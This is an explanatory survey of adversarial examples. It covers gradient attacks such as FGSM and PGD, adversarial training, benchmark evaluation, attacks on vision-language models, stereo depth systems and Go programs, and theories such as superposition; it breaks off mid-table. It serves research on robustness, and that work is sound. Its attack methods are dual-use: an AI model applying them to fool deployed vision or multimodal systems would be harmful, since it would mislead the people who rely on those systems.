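# What remains unexplained about adversarial examples

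## What adversarial examples are and how vulnerability is measured

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly, without changing its true class, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, the attacker makes a small, carefully computed change to the pixel values, and the network then assigns the photograph to an unrelated class, often with high confidence. A person comparing the two versions may see no difference. Researchers first demonstrated the effect in neural networks in 2013. They can now produce such inputs at will and train networks that partly resist them, but they don't agree on why the inputs exist.

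### Classifiers and the discovery of 2013

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class. For an image classifier, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colour channels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A neural network classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for every class $k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. The points where the two highest scores tie make up the decision boundary, and moving an input across it changes the predicted class.

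Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the shortest way across. Given an image $x$ and a wrong class $l$ of their choice, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $f(x+r)$ is the predicted class, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This produced adversarial examples for every sample they tried, in every network they studied. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet, then a leading image network, labelled all of them "ostrich".

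Random noise reduces a network's accuracy much less than computed changes do. Szegedy and colleagues tested both on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. Szegedy and colleagues called the images with computed changes "adversarial examples" and found that many of them also fooled other, separately trained networks.

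A second group found the same effect while working on computer security. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, describes attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. Such a detector computes a single score and flags the file if the score is above zero. The attack follows the slope of the score to lower it, while keeping the altered file within a maximum distance of the original. Deleting content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords, and five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade because their score was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, which left the attack with no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known legitimate ones, the attack could make progress,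 and the neural networks proved easier to evade than they had seemed. Measurements of vulnerability have had this problem ever since, because a weak attack can make a model look robust.

### Perturbations, norms and budgets

Most later work fixes the size of the change in advance and asks whether any change of that size succeeds. For an input $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $y$, the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ with

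$$\arg\max_k f_k(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon .$$

The first condition is that the prediction changes. The second is that the size of the perturbation, measured by a norm, stays within a budget $\epsilon$. Most papers use one of two norms. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$.

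The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets every value move independently up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The usual $L_2$ budget for the same images, 0.5, limits the combined size of all the changes. An attacker can use it to move each of the 3,072 values by a little over 2 levels, or to move a single value by 127 and leave the rest unchanged.

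In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the $L_\infty$ norm by noting that a camera or file format already discards differences smaller than one brightness level, so a classifier should not react to them, however many pixels they affect. That reasoning covers budgets up to about 1/255. Larger budgets rest on a judgement about how far an image can change while keeping its true class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, adopted budgets that earlier work had chosen so that the true class should stay the same. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, it uses 4/255. A budget of half the range of pixel values would be too large, because an attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could be expected to identify. Croce and colleagues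 call resistance to small perturbations in these norms necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since an attacker could also rotate an image or shift its colours.

### Searching with gradients

Training a network means adjusting its weights $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ of an input $x$ a low probability. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is that probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to change them. A white-box attack, which has full access to the model, instead holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. This gives the direction in which to change the image to raise the loss.

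For a small perturbation the loss changes by roughly $\sum_i \delta_i\,\partial L/\partial x_i$. Under an $L_\infty$ budget each $\delta_i$ can be chosen separately, and the best choice is to move every value by the full $\epsilon$, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative. This is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

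The fast gradient sign method needs only one backward pass through the network. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on handwritten digits, where pixels are essentially ink or no ink, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4% and a simpler classifier's to 99.9%. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

The approximation behind the single step gets worse as the input moves, because the gradient at the new point differs from the gradient at the old one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps, recomputed the gradient each time, and clipped the result back into the budget. The general form of this procedure is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

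$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For the $L_\infty$ norm that is simple clipping. Take the red value of 120 again, with steps of 2 levels: after four steps upwards it stands at 128, and a fifth step to 130 is cut back to 128. The search often starts from a random point within the budget, so that repeated runs explore different routes. (The name says descent although the loss goes up; the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.)

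### Training against attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unmodified data. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

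The attacker tries to solve the maximization inside the brackets, and the trainer tries to solve the minimization outside them. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each against the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data, and repeats with the next batch. The perturbations have to be recomputed each time because every update changes the network they are meant to fool.

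PGD is not guaranteed to find the true inner maximum, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to withstand PGD would therefore withstand those attacks too. On CIFAR-10, their network correctly classified 87.3% of unmodified test images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels. Adversarial training also has side effects, including some loss of accuracy on unmodified images.

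### Robust accuracy and why it is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget, including no perturbation at all. Checking every perturbation is infeasible, and even for networks with a single layer the exact calculation is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Researchers instead measure the share of inputs on which their attacks fail. This figure can be higher than the true one but never lower, because a successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, while a better attack might succeed where others failed. Other methods prove that certain inputs are safe and so give a lower bound, but Croce and colleagues leave them out of the leaderboard because they often underestimate robustness by a wide margin.

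Measured robustness can be much higher than the true value. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against the single gradient-sign step, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps, and the 45.8% above against PGD with 20 steps. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one searches for the nearest point across the boundary, and one makes random changes without using gradients. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models with deterministic defences. Measured robustness was lower than originally reported for all but one of them, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13, including one that fell from 31.4% to zero.

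Part of the trouble was numerical. When a network is almost certain of the correct class, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD makes no progress. Dividing all the class scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing any predictions. Croce and Hein showed this on a model that kept 79.67% accuracy under their PGD variant with the cross-entropy loss but only 40.22% under the full set of attacks. By contrast, the CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, which supports their conjecture, at least for that model.

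AutoAttack has since become the usual test of robustness through RobustBench, which is still the most widely used standardised benchmark according to *VanillaBench* (2026). The leaderboard excludes defences that randomise their output or have zero gradients, because standard attacks fail on these for reasons unrelated to robustness. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. The 0% is exact rather than an upper bound, because no stronger attack could lower it.

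### Three definitions

So far we have assumed that the perturbation does not change the true class. We cannot always assume this when proving theorems, and Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* that the literature had been using three different definitions of an adversarial example. Below, $f(x)$ is the predicted class, $c(x)$ is the true class, and $x'$ is the perturbed input.

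| Definition | The attack succeeds if | Possible against a perfect classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Change of prediction | $f(x')\neq f(x)$ | Yes |
| Error region | $f(x')\neq c(x')$ | No |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x')\neq c(x)$ | Yes |

The three definitions agree when the classifier is right about the original input, $f(x)=c(x)$, and the perturbation does not change the true class, $c(x')=c(x)$. Both conditions nearly always hold for accurate image classifiers and small perturbation budgets. Benchmarks in effect use the corrupted-instance definition, because a test set gives the true label only for the original image.

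Without those conditions, the definitions can disagree about how vulnerable a classifier is. A perfect classifier has to change its answer where the true class changes, so an input close to that boundary counts as vulnerable under the first and third definitions even though the classifier never makes a mistake. A classifier can also look very robust under one definition but be easy to push into error. Suppose that inputs are random strings of bits, that the true class is "yes" when 5 particular bits are all 1, and that a learner has arrived at an overcautious rule that answers "yes" only when 100 particular bits, including those 5, are all 1. By the formulas of Diochnos and colleagues, changing the rule's prediction takes about 50 bit flips on average, but reaching an input that the rule gets wrong never takes more than 6. Once the 5 bits that determine the true class are set to 1, the rule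 will almost always still answer "no".

The choice of definition matters most for proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) sort these proofs by definition in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*. Proofs that use the error region apply only to classifiers that already make some mistakes on unperturbed data. At least one proof that uses change of prediction also covers perfect classifiers, so it is not a proof about mistakes.

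### Finding an adversarial example and explaining it

All three definitions require only that a suitable $x'$ exist within the budget, and Diochnos and colleagues point out that finding it might in principle be computationally infeasible. For standard networks it is easy, often taking a single backward pass. This ease explains little, because gradient steps will increase the loss of any differentiable model, and any classifier with more than one class has a decision boundary somewhere. The puzzle is why the boundary lies within 8 levels per colour value of practically every natural image, in networks that classify new images well and tolerate much larger random noise. Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that adversarial inputs might be extremely improbable and yet lie close to almost every test image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every real number, but added that they had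 no deep understanding of how often such inputs occur. In 2026 Salvatore and colleagues still wrote of the phenomenon's "mysterious origins", and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether it arises mainly from the geometry of high-dimensional data or from the way neural networks are built.

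## How widespread the vulnerability is

The network with 94.78% accuracy on unmodified images and 0% under attack is a WideResNet-28-10, a standard 28-layer design for CIFAR-10, and nothing unusual in its training caused the weakness. Undefended networks for larger photographs do no better under attack. Researchers have also found failures in systems that describe images, estimate distances and play board games. Some of these closely resemble the failures caused by small pixel changes in the previous section, while others share little with them beyond the name.

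### Image classifiers and the current standings

Croce and colleagues publish tables with RobustBench that list undefended networks next to the best defended ones:

| Images and budget | Undefended network: clean, robust | Leading defended network: clean, robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 8/255 | 94.78%, 0% | 93.68%, 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 0.5 | 94.78%, 0% | 95.54%, 84.97% |
| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ 4/255 | 76.52%, 0% | 78.62%, 59.68% |

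These records are old. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (July 2026). *VanillaBench* also ranks a different model, MeanSparse, first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with robust accuracies of 75.28% and 62.12%. The tables of Croce and colleagues list the same model at 73.10% and 58.92%. The figures probably differ because *VanillaBench* uses AutoAttack alone, whereas RobustBench aims to list the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, including attacks designed for a particular defence.

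With a form of adversarial training, the WideResNet-28-10 in the CIFAR-10 table also reaches 67.73% robust accuracy and still classifies 92.16% of unmodified images correctly. Much more robust weights therefore exist for this architecture, but standard training doesn't find them, so the 0% does not come from a limit on what the architecture can compute.

The undefended network still correctly classifies 73.46% of CIFAR-10 images altered by fog and other common corruptions, many of them far more visible than a change of 8 levels. A network that hadn't learned its classes well would do badly on these images too, so an explanation has to account for both this accuracy and the network's failures on adversarial examples.

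### Models that connect images and text

CLIP is a model that matches images with captions. It converts each into a vector and scores the match by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 with the caption "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient of the score until the image reached 0.6, twice the typical score of a real photograph. They did this for ordinary captions and for a caption of meaningless letters. The results show that a high score is weak evidence that an image matches its caption, though the images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, because there was no original photograph and no limit on how much the image could change.

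Models that answer in sentences provide better evidence about small changes to real photographs. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) attacked three open models, Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, and asked each what an image showed. They had full access to the models, took 1,000 gradient steps per image, and used 100 ImageNet photographs for each combination of attack and budget. The budgets ran from 0.002 to 0.005 in the $L_\infty$ norm. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, these budgets equal about 0.5 to 1.3 brightness levels, well below the 4 levels of the ImageNet benchmark.

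Because a free description can be partly right, Ramanaik and colleagues measured how far the model's description moved from the one it gave for the clean photograph. At the smallest budget, the descriptions kept roughly their original meaning, and at the largest they had clearly degraded. This is the same phenomenon as in classifiers, except that the model outputs a sentence instead of a class.

Attackers can also fool such models without access to their weights. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) cites a test in which OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that accepts images, was fooled 46% of the time by pictures that earlier work had optimised against a different model, Google's Bard. *A Survey of Adversarial Examples in Computer Vision* (Xu, Lu and Wang, 2025) adds object detection, segmentation, face recognition and video classification to the list of vulnerable tasks.

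### Depth estimation

Many vehicles and robots estimate distance with a stereo camera, which takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A nearby object shifts more between the pictures than a distant one, and the distance follows from

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the distance between the cameras and $d$ is the shift in pixels. The difficult step is finding which point in one picture corresponds to which point in the other. Suppose that $f$ is 1,000 pixels, $B$ is 12 centimetres and the true shift is 12 pixels, so that the object is 10 metres away. If the object carries stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, a match that is off by one stripe gives a shift of 16 or 8 pixels, and a distance of 7.5 or 15 metres.

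*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes how Sara Rampazzi and a team in Florida and Japan exploited this kind of pattern. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, making part of it appear close enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A small, well-placed pattern could be enough. The weakness affected both conventional algorithms and AI models, and Rampazzi points out that ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error. *DepthVanish* (2025) had earlier reported that simply repeated textures mislead stereo systems in digital tests but work poorly as physical patches, which suggests that the pattern's spacing and placement matter a good deal.

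The change here is large and visible, and it works because the two pictures are consistent with several distances. Even a conventional algorithm with no training can make this mistake, so the attack does little to explain why trained networks react to invisible changes. Attacks on the camera itself are harder to explain this way. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), scratches in front of one lens of a stereo camera corrupted its depth estimate, even though the other lens had a clear view. Training the depth models on scratched images did not stop an attacker who then optimised new scratches against the retrained models.

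### Superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. The best programs play far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an attacker could find weaknesses in KataGo with little computation. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

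Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play many games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. The first version won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and retrained the adversary. The new version let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo failed to protect the ring, and the adversary captured it.

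This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and training the adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human amateurs can beat the adversary. Human experts could learn the attack and use it without a computer's help against several superhuman programs.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to close the gap. They examined versions of KataGo whose developer had added examples of the attack to the training data, ran nine rounds of alternating attack and defence themselves, and built a new Go program around a vision transformer. (A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation from local patterns.) They then trained new adversaries against each:

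| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with attack examples, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo with attack examples, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against the attacks that the programs had trained on. KataGo's later versions, for instance, never lost to the original adversary. But a variant of the cyclic attack that looks almost the same to a human player could defeat them. The adversary with the 81% win rate needed less than 5% as much computation as the program it beat. The transformer result rules out the explanation that convolutional networks misjudge long rings because they evaluate groups by local patterns. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which a program only faces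 an opponent that chooses moves the same way it does.

### Whether these are the same phenomenon

The Go adversary plays a whole game of legal moves to reach a position unlike those in normal play, whereas an attack on an image classifier starts from a particular input and changes it slightly. Tseng and colleagues therefore could not use a perturbation budget. They asked whether the program makes losing blunders that a human would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs, and whether more search during play repairs the weakness. Of the three definitions in the previous section, only the error-region one fits, because the other two refer to an original input.

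Wang and colleagues mention another experiment on KataGo that more closely resembles adversarial examples for images. Lan and colleagues added two stones to a board, barely changing the winning chances estimated by a deeper search, and KataGo with little search then played badly. Wang and colleagues consider this unrealistic as an attack, since anyone who could force moves on KataGo could make it resign. But as a test of the network, it has both features of an adversarial example, because the board changes only slightly and the true answer stays nearly the same.

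Tseng and colleagues list language models with image classifiers and Go programs as systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs, some of which contain strings of characters that mean nothing to a human reader. Text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. One could limit the number of changed words instead, but inserting a single "not" can reverse the correct answer. Adding a meaningless string leaves the original request intact, so the correct answer stays the same, but a reader will see the string at once. Inside the model, each symbol becomes a list of numbers, and from there on the calculation is as continuous as in an image network. The same mechanism could therefore be at work, though the visible failures alone don't establish that it is.

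For these reasons, a theory of small perturbations doesn't have to explain the cyclic attack. Gaps in self-play might explain the Go failures, but they would not explain why a network fails on an image that differs by a few brightness levels from one it classifies correctly. The Go results do show that a system can perform very well on average and still have failures that are easy to find, even when it trains by playing against an opponent.

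### Model size and extra computation

Larger models are somewhat more robust to image changes that were not computed specifically to fool them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models, with training sets from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in model size lowered the success rate of attacks by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data lowered it by only 3.2%. If these are percentage points, going from the smallest training set to the largest would lower the success rate by about 14 points. Some models trained on carefully selected data, such as DINOv2, were more robust than others trained on much more data.

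The "attacks" in this comparison were random changes, masks over parts of the image, altered objects, corruptions and changes of style. None used the model's gradients, so the results are more comparable to the undefended WideResNet's 73.46% on corrupted images than to its 0% on adversarial examples. They don't show that size alone protects a model against a white-box attack. The standard benchmark can't easily settle this either, because a small and a large undefended network can both score 0% at 8/255 even if one takes a perturbation twice as large to fool. A fair comparison would measure the smallest perturbation that fools each network.

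More computation at the time of use helps in some cases, and seems to help most once training has removed part of the weakness. KataGo lost about 97% of its games to the cyclic adversary when it searched 4,096 positions per move, and still lost 72% with roughly 2,400 times as much search (10 million positions). Search helped much more after the nine rounds of attack and defence. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 positions won only 4% at 4,096, though another adversary, from the last of the nine rounds, still won 42% at 65,536.

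*Get RICH or Die Scaling* makes a similar argument about models that reason in text before answering. If an attack has corrupted the model's internal representation of an image, further reasoning relies on that corrupted representation, and perhaps no amount of reasoning will overcome the attack. In earlier work the paper cites, adversarial training raised the performance of image-text models on attacked visual reasoning tasks from 0% to 60%.

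### Possible exceptions

Practically every input to an image network can be misclassified after a small change. Simpler classifiers can be much less exposed. For example, if an alarm sounds above 38 degrees and an attacker can change the reading by 0.1, only readings between 37.9 and 38.1 are at risk. Image networks are vulnerable even on easy tasks. Handwritten digits are about the simplest images in common use, yet adversarial examples reduced the accuracy of Szegedy and colleagues' digit network to 0%.

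Robustness is also easy to get if accuracy doesn't matter. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 image "cat" never changes its answer, so its robust accuracy equals its clean accuracy of 10%. A real exception to the vulnerability would have to be accurate on natural images and robust without having been trained for it.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which give an input the class of the closest training example, come with a simple guarantee. Let $d_{\text{own}}$ be the distance from a correctly classified input to the closest training example of its class, and $d_{\text{other}}$ the distance to the closest one of any other class. A perturbation of length $r$ can increase the first distance by at most $r$ and reduce the second by at most $r$, so the answer cannot change as long as

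$$r<\frac{d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{own}}}{2}.$$

If an image is at distance 10 from the nearest training image of one class and 12 from the nearest of any other class, no perturbation shorter than 1 can change the label a nearest-neighbour classifier gives it. But the guarantee covers only very small perturbations when the two distances are almost equal, and comparing raw pixels is a poor way to recognise objects in photographs.

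A decision tree classifies an input by a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one value with a threshold. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$, its answer is safe if every value it tests lies more than $\epsilon$ from the threshold. If one value lies closer, a small change can send the input down another branch and possibly to another class. A tree's output is constant between thresholds, so PGD has no gradient to follow there. A failed PGD attack would therefore not show that the tree is robust.

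## What an explanation would have to account for

The bare existence of adversarial examples is a weak guide to their cause, because many different theories predict it. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list six phenomena that an explanation should cover. They argue that all six follow from superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. Their list is just as useful for judging other explanations:

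- Essentially all neural networks have adversarial examples.
- The perturbations look like fine-grained noise, with no visible trace of the class that the network reports.
- Adversarial examples made on one model often fool others that were trained independently.
- Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unmodified images.
- Adversarially trained networks are easier to interpret, with neurons that correspond to concepts people recognise.
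- Networks trained on attacked images, labelled with the wrong classes the attacks aimed for, learn to classify ordinary images correctly.

The list leaves out three facts that are harder for a theory to fit in hindsight. One is the size of the smallest perturbation that works. Changing pixels by 8 brightness levels is more than enough to fool a CIFAR-10 network, but a theory that shows only that the decision boundary is "close" would be equally true if fooling the network took 80.

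Transfer also fails often. The pictures optimised against Bard, for example, failed to fool o1 more than half the time. Transfer should nearly always succeed if all networks had the same weaknesses, and nearly always fail if each had its own. An explanation has to account for why some adversarial examples transfer and others don't.

The remaining omission is human vision. People also learn to recognise objects from examples, but the perturbations that fool networks barely affect them. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, published in eLife, reanalysed data from an earlier study, added new experiments, and found only weak agreement between people and networks. The earlier study had claimed that people can guess which label a network will give an adversarial image. A theory that applies to every accurate classifier of natural images therefore has to explain why people seem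 much less susceptible.

### Four tests

An explanation of adversarial examples has to cover networks trained on real data as well as toy models. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most total evidence. A small linear network has to pass this evidence through a hidden layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, so the classes have to share directions. They also trained vision transformers on photographs, narrowing the layer before the class scores, and used the overlap between classes to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions,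 which forced the classes to overlap, but only 0.16 when it had 10, enough for each class to have its own.

**Does it predict a number in advance?** In the linear network, the hidden layer is $h=W_e x$ and the score of class $k$ is $w_k^\top h$. The best perturbation of a given $L_2$ length for turning class $j$ into class $k$ satisfies

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_k-w_j).$$

Stevinson and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 between this direction and the perturbations that PGD found, compared with 0.00 for random directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two scores, which PGD would roughly follow whether or not the classes overlapped. A more demanding test would be to predict how many brightness levels are needed to fool a particular network, using its training data or its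 weights, before anyone attacks it.

Their prediction about transfer is riskier. If overlap determines which attacks work, networks that arrange their classes the same way should share adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations in the artificial data, which changed how similarly separate networks arranged their classes. Transfer rose from 5% with uncorrelated data to 33% with paired classes and 98% with correlations that fixed the whole arrangement. The theory predicted the order of these results but not the percentages.

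An explanation would have to show that changing the supposed cause changes robustness. Stevinson and colleagues kept the hidden layer of the toy network the same size and increased the number of classes, and robust accuracy fell steadily. That is better evidence than a comparison between standard and adversarially trained networks, because adversarial training changes many properties at once, and any of them will correlate with robustness. Gorton and Lewis could vary superposition directly only in toy models. In real networks they varied robustness and measured superposition indirectly, so those experiments test the effect of robustness on superposition, but their explanation needs evidence of the reverse effect.

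**An explanation should predict when vulnerability will be absent.** When the toy network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, it gave each class its own direction, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. The theory explains this result because, without overlap, an attacker can only raise a class's score by adding evidence for that class, and enough evidence to change the prediction also changes the true class. A theory based only on the architecture, or only on the number of pixels, can't make this kind of prediction, because adversarial training makes the same WideResNet far more robust without changing either.

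### When the measurement is wrong

All of this depends on measuring robustness correctly. *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Brendel and Bethge, 2017) examined a proposal that networks become robust if training pushes their neurons towards saturation, where each neuron is almost fully on or off. It reproduced the effect in a small network that classifies digits. When attacked with a single gradient-sign step, the ordinary version was 2.5% accurate and the saturated version was 96.6% accurate. Taken at face value, this result shows that saturating neurons makes a network far more robust.

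But for 97.9% of the images, every element of the saturated network's gradient was exactly zero, so the attack left those images unchanged. Brendel and Bethge made the neurons' response slightly less steep when computing the gradient, then applied the resulting perturbations to the unmodified saturated network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. Without the original proposal's code, they could not rule out that its networks differed from their own. Still, the reproduction shows that a theory can pass the intervention test because of a rounding error.

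Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were said to resist white-box attacks, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, reducing four of the seven to 0% accuracy. The other two defences, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, used adversarial training.

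Gradients can disappear in several ways. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the network. Values of 118 and 119 both become 112, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero. Athalye and colleagues attack such defences by running the real defence forwards but treating the rounding as if it left the image unchanged when computing the gradient. If the network's score depends on a given colour value, the gradient now shows which way to change it. Raising the input by 3 levels, from 118 to 121, then raises the rounded value by 16, from 112 to 128. For defences that randomly transform their input, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws. If a defence runs a long internal computation that makes gradients vanish or explode, the attacker can search over a different set of variables.

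A defence that only blocks the gradient can mislead theorists as well as users. When cleaning an image before classification appears to restore accuracy, a theorist would naturally conclude that adversarial perturbations are a removable kind of noise. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion if the cleaning step only blocked the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of hidden gradients:

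- A single step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks without gradients work better than attacks with them.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- Even an unlimited budget does not bring the attack to 100% success.

They warned that these five signs might not cover every case. Researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test, according to *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022). A defence can show none of the signs and still appear robust only because its gradients are hidden.

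Even when the gradients are usable, we may learn little about robustness from their shape. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded the path of PGD attacks on a small network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The paper compares two adversarially trained versions of the network, one trained with a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other with 0.2. Under attacks with the larger budget, the first kept 8.35% accuracy and the second 68.24%. Yet their average losses rose in almost the same way during an attack, and Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably measure robustness.

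That conclusion goes further than the data, because Durgule recorded the curves at the smaller budget, where the two versions were about equally robust (72.98% and 75.26%) and one would expect similar curves. The result for gradient directions is stronger. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for one version and 0.20 for the other, despite their similar robustness at that budget. So a network can resist attacks without having steady gradients, at least in this one small example. A theory that explains vulnerability by the local shape of the loss would therefore have to show separately that this shape affects robust accuracy.

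### Sufficient and necessary causes

A cause is sufficient if it produces vulnerability by itself, and necessary if there is no vulnerability without it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient, and their results with vision transformers support this caution. Attacks still succeeded when the last layer had a dimension for every class, and the overlap between classes then predicted little about the attacks. Overlap in earlier layers might be responsible, or something else might be.

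Attackers use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, which makes causes hard to separate. Suppose one weakness lets an attacker fool a network with a perturbation of 2 brightness levels, and an unrelated weakness requires 3. Removing the first weakness raises the smallest successful perturbation from 2 to 3, but the benchmark doesn't show this improvement, just as it can fail to show differences between small and large networks. An experimenter who looked only at robust accuracy would wrongly conclude that the first weakness had no effect.

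### Rivals or different levels

Many of the proposed explanations describe different stages of the same process:

| Level | Typical claim |
|---|---|
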